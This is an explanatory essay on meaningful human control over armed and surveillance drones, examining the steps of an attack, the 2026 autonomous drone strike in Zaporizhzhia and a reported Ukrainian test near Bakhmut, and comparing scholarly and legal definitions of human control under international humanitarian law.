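# Meaningful human control over armed and surveillance drones: ethical perspectives and human-machine teaming

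## Drones, autonomy and the steps of an attack

People have meaningful human control (MHC) over a system when their influence on it is informed, timely and effective enough for them to be answerable for its effects. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers use the term mostly for weapons, and today especially for drones. A drone is an aircraft with no person on board, steered by a distant pilot, its own software or both. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, some drones now search for and attack targets with no link to a human operator. Ukrainian investigators believe that one of them killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Judging such deaths legally or morally requires some knowledge of how an attack unfolds and which parts of it people still carry out.

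### Types of drone and degrees of autonomy

Most drones carry no weapon, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the subject. They map terrain, deliver aid or carry out surveillance. A surveillance drone gathers pictures and other signals for people or software to interpret. It harms nobody directly, but what it shows can affect whether someone else fires. For example, a peacekeeping patrol with an unarmed drone might shoot, or hold its fire, because of a shape on a screen. An armed drone either releases a munition or is itself the munition and explodes on impact. Drones vary widely in size and price. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, describes a range from large, complex military aircraft to small portable ones, and adds that people can convert civilian models into cheap disposable weapons.

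The same aircraft often carries out both surveillance and strikes. A text in an ICRC legal casebook describes remotely piloted aircraft that circle for long periods and send near-real-time video around the clock, which shortens the time between sighting a target and firing at it. According to the same text, this long observation before a strike is an advantage for civilians, provided that the attacker strictly obeys the law. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a front-facing camera, give the pilot much less opportunity to observe the target. The ICRC warns that their low-resolution images often make it hard to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Having a human pilot therefore does not guarantee that anyone has clearly seen what the drone is about to hit.

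What a drone carries doesn't determine how much a person steers it. In remote piloting, a person flies the drone over a live link, which the enemy can jam if it uses radio. One way to avoid jamming is to connect the drone by fibre-optic cable, which gives a jammer no signal to attack. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Another is a mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another. Long-range Russian attack drones now carry cameras and use such networks, according to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*. Although a cable limits where a drone can go, armies facing heavy jamming therefore have ways to keep a person connected, which bears on the argument that jamming leaves no choice but autonomy.

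Terminal guidance, a third remedy, takes over some of the pilot's work. The pilot still chooses the target, such as a particular truck, but software steers the drone through the last stretch towards it, even if the link breaks. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the technology commentator Maksym Savanevskyi explains why such guidance can make electronic jamming less effective.

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Selecting a target and applying force to it are a weapon's critical functions, and autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon an autonomous weapon system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper, expressly excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has defined in advance. It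 also excludes decision support systems (DSS), which are software that gathers, interprets and presents information for a person who decides.

In a weapon that counts as autonomous, sensors measure heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of object, such as the infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack. The user knows the profile and roughly the area, but cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

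A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine already is in one sense, since a footstep is enough to set it off, as the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde notes in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Unlike a mine, a drone can move around in search of a target. In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says AI-equipped drones are new because they can pick targets that nobody had determined beforehand and adapt to their surroundings.

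Terminal guidance and full autonomy can be technically similar in a drone, since both need a camera, a small computer and software that recognises objects. With terminal guidance, a person has chosen a specific truck as the target, whereas with autonomy in the critical functions, the software searches for any truck. An observer on the ground could not tell the two apart, and someone examining the wreckage may also have trouble.

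### From detection to damage assessment

Armies divide an attack into steps in various ways, but the order is broadly the same. *Detection* establishes that something is there, perhaps a warm spot in a field. *Recognition* establishes what kind of thing it is, such as a vehicle or an animal. *Identification* establishes which one it is, such as an enemy troop carrier, a farmer's tractor or a truck belonging to one's own side. If there are several possible targets, a person or a machine ranks them. Then comes *approval*, the decision to attack, followed by the *strike* and by *damage assessment*, which establishes what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt. Mistakes in early steps affect later ones. If a tractor is misidentified as a troop carrier, an officer may approve the attack without knowing that the target is a tractor.

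Three terms usually describe the human role in an attack. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, a person *on the loop* can only interrupt it, and a person *out of the loop* has no part in it after launch. Strictly, the terms describe the attack as a whole, but one can also ask what role a person has at each step.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
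|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spots the object or checks every alert | Can dismiss an alert that software has raised | Software scans alone |
| Recognition | Decides what kind of object it is | Can correct the software's label | The label stands unchecked |
| Identification | Confirms that it is the intended object | Can reject a match while time remains | A match with the target profile is enough |
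| Approval | Must order the attack before it can begin | Can veto an attack that will otherwise proceed | Made the last decision at launch |
| Strike | Steers the weapon or commits it to the chosen target | Watches and can break off | Cannot break off |
| Damage assessment | Examines the pictures and judges the result | Can question the software's report | Receives nothing from the drone |

Human control can vary within a single attack. For a drone with terminal guidance, a person is in the loop when the attack is approved, but possibly not in the last seconds of flight. In current American practice, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), AI may help detect, identify and rank targets, while a human makes the final decision to engage. Many older defensive weapons have a person on the loop. For example, guns that shoot down missiles approaching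 a ship can fire by themselves, but an operator can cancel the firing. The ICRC finds that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and that armies use most of these weapons where there are no civilians.

The columns also affect one another, since taking a person out of the strike tends to weaken the damage assessment. A drone that flies without a data link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, so investigators struggle to check whether the attack was lawful, according to Small Wars Journal.

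The law places its heaviest demands on people at the approval step. Three principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, apply here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry it out to do everything feasible to avoid or minimise civilian harm. All three principles require judgement about a particular situation, and the ICRC holds that humans cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Before switching on an autonomous weapon, the user must therefore judge every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Those strikes become harder to foresee as the area and time increase.

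An attack can be lawful without being morally right, and philosophers judge whether it is right in different ways. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they ask whether a weapon leads to more or less harm than the alternatives. Deontologists hold that people have duties and rights that good results cannot simply override, so they ask whether some ways of killing wrong the victim however many lives they save. Virtue ethicists focus on character, so they ask what a just, brave and prudent person would do with such a weapon and how using it shapes the user.

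### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a small model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It was one of about six launched in waves. It hit a wall before reaching its target, exploded and scattered fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The explosion killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital.

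The claim that no person was steering became widely known on 24 August, when *The New York Times* published the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, describes their evidence. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Inside the wreckage investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so the experts could open its files. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view below to hold its course, and code that they said showed what kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

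From this, the investigators concluded that people had trained the software to recognise propane tanks, then decided to launch the drone, set its course and chose a specific petrol station. They believe the software picked its final target by itself on the approach. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the same sequence.

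Other accounts describe the human role slightly differently. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks at the station, which suggests that they chose the tanks too. The accounts are consistent if people chose the place and the type of object, and the software then found a particular tank and committed the drone to attacking it. On that reading, the drone was an autonomous weapon system by the ICRC's definition, though a tightly constrained one. If someone had marked a particular tank in advance, the same hardware would have been performing something close to terminal guidance.

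There is strong evidence that no operator controlled the drone during the flight, since a drone with no antenna and no radio emissions has no ordinary way of receiving orders. This doesn't prove that software chose the target, because such a drone can also fly to preset coordinates. The case that software made the choice rests on the code, which only the Ukrainian side, a party to the war, has described. Meduza points out that the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed two other wrecked drones, and that the remains of the one that killed do not appear in the article. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this independently supports only the claims about the hardware. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The investigators'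 account is the best available, but someone outside the war would need access to the code to settle what the software could and could not select.

Even on that account, the software did not select the three people who died. The drone was apparently heading for a tank when it failed to get round a building. A human pilot can also hit a building, but without the link, nobody had the chance to see people near the station and turn the drone away. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who describes the victims as sheltering civilians, asks who intended their deaths and answers that the operators selected a category of target, not individual victims. In cases like this, philosophers suspect a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. His description omits that the operators also chose a petrol station in a city, where anyone could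 expect to find civilians.

Choosing propane tanks as the target creates a further difficulty because a fuel tank, unlike a warship, is not a military objective by its nature. It becomes one only through its use or purpose, and it looks the same whether it supplies an army or civilian motorists. The ICRC argues that general target profiles are poorly suited to such objects because their status depends on context, not shape. Anyone who judged this station's military value had to do so before launch.

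The Insider quotes Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, as calling the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe something broader, that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower wording is safer because mines also have no human in the loop and have killed civilians for generations.

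### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a one-off trial two years earlier in which autonomous Ukrainian drones may have killed people. Ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, flew towards the Russian lines near Bakhmut and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets within a set area and attacked whatever it found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no connection or video feed during the attack.

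The reports that give a date for the test agree. Tom's Hardware places it in 2024, and Small Wars Journal places it around the middle of that year, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The toll is less precise than some headlines suggest. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyi as speaking of "a couple of" soldiers and one truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two soldiers, and the article by Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives at least two. Nothing in these accounts points to a second count, so the toll can only be given as "about two" soldiers.

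Nobody watched the killing either. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) recounts that human pilots sent other drones to inspect the area afterwards, and these found the dead. The claim that the autonomous drones killed them is an inference, since other weapons could have done so at a contested front. The whole story also comes from one man in the industry, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, so the word "confirmed" in Wilkins's title is too strong. On the other hand, it would be odd for a Ukrainian manufacturer to invent an episode that fits so poorly with his government's official position, and the technology it requires is modest.

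If it happened as he described, the test left more to the machine than the Zaporizhzhia strike did. The Russian operators apparently specified a place and a type of object, whereas the Ukrainian team specified only an area and accepted anything in it as a target, including people. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can reliably recognise a surrender. Limits on an attack's targets are separate from limits on its surroundings, and the team seems to have been stricter about the second. It chose ground at the front line, where there were presumably far fewer civilians than at a city petrol station.

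### What is in use and what is on trial

Terminal guidance is widely used. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, machine vision was used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Semafor likewise reports that AI is often used in the final stages of strikes that humans have planned, and in October LB.ua reported that the use of drones with AI was growing. Remote piloting continues, as the National Guard's cables show.

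Full autonomy in the critical functions of attack drones is still on trial, but in a real war. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea; nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August. But on 3 July, three days before the fatal strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, passed on a warning from a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash that Russia had begun to use an autonomous version of the Molniya en masse in Zaporizhzhia. This need not contradict Ukraine's description of a test, since an army can try out an unfinished weapon in large numbers, and people under the flight path run the same risk either way.

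According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets by themselves, and even prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This policy is hard to reconcile with the reports of widespread terminal guidance or with Fedorov's account of Crimea. A Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA says more modestly that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and that people always make the key decisions.

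Whether autonomous weapons have "arrived" depends on which weapons are meant. In August 2026, with treaty talks still unfinished, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the warning and quoted Laurent Gisel of the ICRC as saying that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield and in broader environments. Gisel's remark covers all autonomous weapons, including missile defences and mines, while the joint warning concerns weapons that select people as targets. If Kokhanovskyi's account is true, a few quadcopters had already selected human targets autonomously near Bakhmut in 2024.

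## Meaningful human control and its definitions

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". The organisation first used it in a 2013 paper on British policy, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015) in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. By May 2014 it was a major theme when states discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, point to an earlier use in a text on robotic warfare from 2001 or 2002.

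Diplomats liked the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it shifted discussion to what people must do. That looked easier to negotiate than where automation ends and autonomy begins, on which they could not agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that anyone can understand the phrase without technical knowledge, and that it is ambiguous enough for governments with different aims to adopt. Article 36 deliberately left it ambiguous, offering it as a way to organise a debate and leaving states to work out its content.

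In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without being clearly aware of what is happening, does not exercise substantive control. Together, these premises imply that human control is necessary and must meet a certain standard of quality, which the word "meaningful" refers to but does not specify.

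The premise about machines is a common opinion stated without a reason, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a sufficiently accurate weapon could do without people. The premise about the button is harder to reject, because a person can be in the loop and still control nothing that matters. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate this with a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences, and a wire between the bulb and the weapon would do the same job.

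### What the user must know and be able to do

In its 2013 paper, Article 36 asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability for the outcome. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, expanded this to four elements in a background paper of April 2016:

- *Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent.* Reliability includes failing safely, so that a breakdown does not itself cause harm. Transparency means that the people who actually use the weapon can understand how it works.
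- *Accurate information.* The user needs to know what outcome the attack is meant to achieve and to avoid, what the weapon will treat as a target and how widely its explosion reaches, and who and what is in the area.
- *Timely judgement and action, with the potential to intervene.* A person must activate the weapon while the information is still current.
- *Accountability.* It extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

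All four are matters of degree, and Moyes sets no minimum for any of them. When surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation always mean less control, because people come and go and the commander's own purpose may change. But a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. For a weapon that operates for a long time, some means of stopping it "may be necessary", which is weaker than requiring that every attack be stoppable. Roff and Moyes are more lenient on one point, allowing the timely intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". If another machine intervenes, they leave what remains of the human role to the person who starts the process and those who must answer for it.

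Article 36 wants this control over "individual attacks". The word "attack" matters because, under IHL, an attack is the unit that people must judge. It may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or purpose. Moyes worries that armies with autonomous weapons will gradually stretch this unit until one legal judgement covers a whole region for days. A commander could then approve a large operation on its overall balance, even though many of its strikes would be unlawful if judged individually. In his view, a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person has made a fresh judgement and can act on it.

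Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, started instead with weapons already in use and asked what kind of control people have over them. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile, yet few would say that the pilot lacks control. At least 30 countries have defences that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles under human supervision but without a separate human command for every shot. From such cases Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its users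 have proper training.

Recall after launch is deliberately absent from these components. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of autonomous weapons, demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Since almost no weapon in history has met ICRAC's standard, it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

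The reply is effective against ICRAC's wording, but it also treats past practice as a standard, and Roff and Moyes list how far current practice should shape expectations as an open question. People accepted thrown rocks when they had no way to recall them. An army that can stay connected to a drone through a fibre-optic cable or a mesh network, but sends one without any link, gives up an ability to recall it that rock throwers never had.

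Scholars also disagree about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some treat it as a means of complying with existing law, while others treat it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every rule of IHL and still be unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre identify three problems that could support the second view because they might remain even if a weapon complied with the law: nobody might be accountable when the weapon malfunctions, moral judgements might pass to something that is not a moral agent, and a weapon that is lawful when it works might do enormous damage when it doesn't. As an example of malfunction, they cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the pilots.

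### Jobs for people and levels of supervision

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian scholars who belong to ICRAC, think it is a mistake to seek a single formula for meaningful human control. The Dutch government, for example, has held that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. This might be enough for a strike on a bunker at a known location, but it would also allow a weapon to search for targets among civilians for hours. Requiring a person to control every shot would prevent that, but it would also forbid anti-rocket defences that hardly anyone objects to.

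Their alternative starts from the roles people are needed to fill, and derives one role from each of the three main arguments against autonomous weapons. Because such weapons may breach IHL, a person must act as a *fail-safe* to prevent breaches. Because it may be impossible to hold anyone to account, a person must be the *locus of accountability*. And because human dignity is at stake, a *moral agent*, which no existing machine is, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

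How closely somebody must supervise the weapon then depends on the circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can abort.
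5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 subdivide "in the loop", level 4 is "on the loop" and level 5 is "out of the loop". Distinguishing level 2 from level 3 is useful because choosing among several candidates requires more of a person than approving or rejecting one.

If-then rules connect the scale to particular weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the required level of human control. For instance, level 4 may be enough if a weapon only defends an occupied base against incoming rockets. Level 3 may be enough if planners have already identified and mapped a military objective. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon less predictable, so it requires stricter human control. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default, and states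 would have to agree on every exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control.

A person can do one of the three jobs without being able to do the others. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack could be held to blame for it without having had any real chance to act as a fail-safe. An approval at level 3 might be no better than pressing the button when the bulb lights up. The scale describes a person's place in the procedure, but not whether they can do anything useful there. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this and add requirements for training and design. Operators must receive understandable information about the machine's processing and an explanation of why it proposes a particular action.

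### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, ask under what conditions people are responsible for ordinary actions. They then ask what happens to those conditions when a machine carries out part of the action. They set aside the question of who operates which controls.

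They build on a theory from the debate about free will. *Compatibilists* hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes, like everything else. On this view, responsibility depends on the right kind of control, not on a special power that would be lost as soon as a machine took over a task. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this kind of control *guidance control*, and it has two conditions.

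The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise strong reasons to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to do so. We excuse the failure because the fear prevents the person from acting on those reasons.

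The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by understanding that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that they are relying on chance and can't afterwards blame the coin. By contrast, a brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

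Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then widen the process. In a drone attack, it includes the commander, the operator, the screens, the software and the aircraft, and perhaps the designers and the people who wrote the rules. Each of the two conditions now applies to this whole arrangement.

*Tracking* is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of people. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. Suppose that *P* stands for "there are children at the target" and that an officer uses some method *M* to find out. *M* tracks *P* if both of the following hold:

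- If *P* were true, the officer using *M* would believe *P*.
- If *P* were false, the officer using *M* would not believe *P*.

Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a single correct result proves little. One image classifier did well at separating pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon has to detect the relevant facts and also respond to the reasons they provide, so that the attack does not take place if children are present. Tracking is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

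*Tracing* is the condition that an outcome leads back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for the outcome. A drunk driver, for example, can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. For a weapon system, at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy it must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

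Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose that programmers know a drone's weaknesses very well but assume that commanders will decide how to use it. The commanders know that the decision is theirs but overestimate the drone because they were poorly trained. Tracing fails here even though the two groups together have both kinds of understanding.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. This kind of control can extend across distance and time, provided the system keeps responding in the right way. It can even come from arranging the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly could remain under control if planners keep cyclists off the road it uses. By the same logic, a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might track its crew's reasons if it operates only where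 nothing else flies at that speed.

A person at the controls doesn't guarantee tracking either. The pilot of a small attack drone might attack a blurred figure in a field. If the pilot would have attacked the same blur whether it was a soldier or a farmer, the attack did not respond to the difference that mattered most. The peacekeeping patrol with its unarmed drone raises the same problem, although no machine there applies force. Software might label a long object in someone's hands as a rifle, and a soldier might then fire. If the soldier would have fired on the same label when the object was a shovel, the patrol's use of force was not tracking the relevant reason, even though a human saw the screen and pulled the trigger. Definitions that apply only to autonomous weapons do not cover this case.

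The weak point of tracking is the word "relevant", because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and their examples imply different answers. They say that current autonomous weapons fail to track because they cannot follow the reasoning that IHL requires. But they also describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon incapable of complying with the law, gets the military advantage she wanted, and satisfies both conditions, because the weapon responded to *her* reasons. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good, so the second example is consistent with their general view. Still, tracking is much harder to satisfy if the relevant reasons are those of the law than if they are whatever the commander wants.

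Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even when everyone agrees which reasons are relevant, those reasons may not single out one best action. Proportionality in war seems to be an example, since expected civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and two conscientious officers might weigh them differently. In such a case, a system that responds correctly to every reason would still have to pick one action. Whoever sets the rule for picking has made a moral choice, possibly without noticing, and Kozlovski argues that this also makes tracing harder to achieve.

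### Four properties for designers

Engineers need more specific guidance than an instruction to build a drone that tracks moral reasons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore derive four properties that a design team can work on. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, arrived at the properties by discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and software that screens job applicants. They did not test whether systems with these properties produce better outcomes, and the applications to drones below are only illustrations.

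The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system morally ought to be used. They give the example of a hammer, which can be used to injure somebody but shouldn't be. Similarly, a designer might exclude cities from a drone's domain even after establishing that it can recognise fuel tanks there.

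People and software should also have *compatible representations* of the situation and of each other. If "vehicle" means any large warm object to the software and an enemy truck to the operator, the two are not working on the same task. *Responsibility should match ability and authority*, so nobody should be held responsible for a drone they lacked the ability to stop or the authority to ground. Finally, *explicit links* should connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Logging each launch under a named officer who knows what the drone can and can't recognise would be a modest start.

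The first two properties mainly serve tracking and the last two mainly tracing. All four make failures easier to find before anyone gets hurt, but the designer still has to decide whose values define the domain, which is the "relevant reasons" problem again.

### Control fixed before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood defends the most permissive definition considered here, that a weapon is under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will. The user must understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and be able to narrow the possible results beforehand, but nobody needs to watch it afterwards.

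Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers have stopped work but tanks are still deployed. The user can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, require agreement between several sensors and load a list of markings it must not attack. Each restriction rules out some possible mistakes. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood says that people must be in the *policy loop*, where they set the rules the weapon follows, but need not be in the *firing loop*, where the weapon carries them out.

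### The strike in Zaporizhzhia under each definition

The investigators say that people chose a petrol station and trained software to find propane tanks, and that the drone flew without a link and hit a wall on the way. The table applies each definition to that account.

| Definition | Deciding point | Under meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36: four elements | People chose the place, but the drone failed dangerously and nobody could intervene | Probably not |
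| Horowitz and Scharre: three components | The launch was a conscious decision; the planners' information and the quality of testing are unknown | Undecided |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini: jobs and levels | Software made the final selection with no further human involvement | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Nothing reported about the software suggests that it would have turned away from civilians | No, if the relevant reasons are those of IHL |
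| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Someone must have understood both the drone's limits and their own responsibility | Possibly |
| Wood: extension of the user's will | People set the place and the type of target in advance | Yes, if they knew the drone's limits |

Much of the disagreement comes from the missing link. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, it is enough to decide the case, because level 5 is never acceptable. For Horowitz and Scharre and for Wood, the answer depends instead on what the planners understood about the station, the people around it and the drone's ability to avoid buildings. Most of that information could come only from the Russian side. A definition that depends on the state of mind of the people who launched the weapon may be philosophically sound and still be very hard for an outsider to apply.

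The levels depend only on who chose the target. If somebody had marked a particular tank before launch, a human would have made the final choice of target, and the case would move from level 5 towards level 1. The drone could still have hit the same wall and killed the same three people.

Even if IHL is set aside and only the operators' reasons are relevant, the collision makes it harder to judge whether the drone tracked those reasons. The operators presumably wanted it to reach the petrol station, and it did not respond to a building in its path. But tracking concerns how the drone would behave in a range of circumstances, which one crash doesn't establish.

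A "yes" in the table means that the strike was under the operators' control, which makes them more clearly answerable for the deaths. A "no" is a condemnation of the weapon, or of the decision to use it, but may make it harder to attribute particular deaths to a particular person. Someone who wants the planners tried therefore has some reason to hope that Wood is right.

### Whether software is already human control

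People write the software, choose the training images and load the target profile. One could conclude that a drone attacking on its own only carries out human decisions, so that autonomous control is indirect human control and the demand for more human control is confused. Roff and Moyes took this idea seriously, listing among their open questions how far human control can be programmed into a machine. Wood accepts much of it. He holds that machines never decide anything but only execute processes that people have set up, so it is inaccurate to say that machines choose who lives and dies.

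Article 36 bases its answer on IHL, which requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to assess a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. A programmer who wrote the code months earlier, without knowing where anyone would use it, has made no such assessment. This holds however capable the software becomes, because the law requires people to make the judgement. The argument is much weaker against a commander who sets a place, a time and a type of target an hour before launch, since that commander may well have judged this particular attack. Applying it therefore requires identifying which human decision the software implements, when somebody made that decision, and what they knew.

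Software can also behave in ways that no one chose. The people who built the classifier that confused wolves with snow did not choose snow as the criterion. Software trained to recognise propane tanks might similarly have learned to respond to any white cylinder beside a road, and the people who trained it might not have found out. Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch, while *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under some restricted conditions. Excluding learning after launch does not remove the snow problem, because it arises during training. Wood's requirement that users know their weapon's limits helps only with limits that testing has revealed.

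The objection fails because causing something is not the same as controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that does not respond to reasons with a person acting under a powerful drug, whose movements still come from that person's own mind. Human decisions produce every weapon, including those that go badly wrong, so if this were enough for control, every weapon would be under human control.

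### Too vague or too strong

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". This shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Article 36 replied a year later that critics were fixating on an adjective, since states would still have to say what the control consists of if the word were "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary". Official wording supports this limited point. American policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the CCW's experts now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", neither of which is more precise. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, prefers "mindful human control", to return the emphasis to the human mind.

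The reply defends the phrase as a topic for negotiation, which doesn't help a commander who has to decide quickly whether to launch. Scholars have since produced definitions that do give guidance, but their guidance conflicts, as the Zaporizhzhia case shows. The complaint of vagueness is therefore weaker against the individual definitions, but it still holds against the phrase itself when a government endorses it without saying which definition it accepts.

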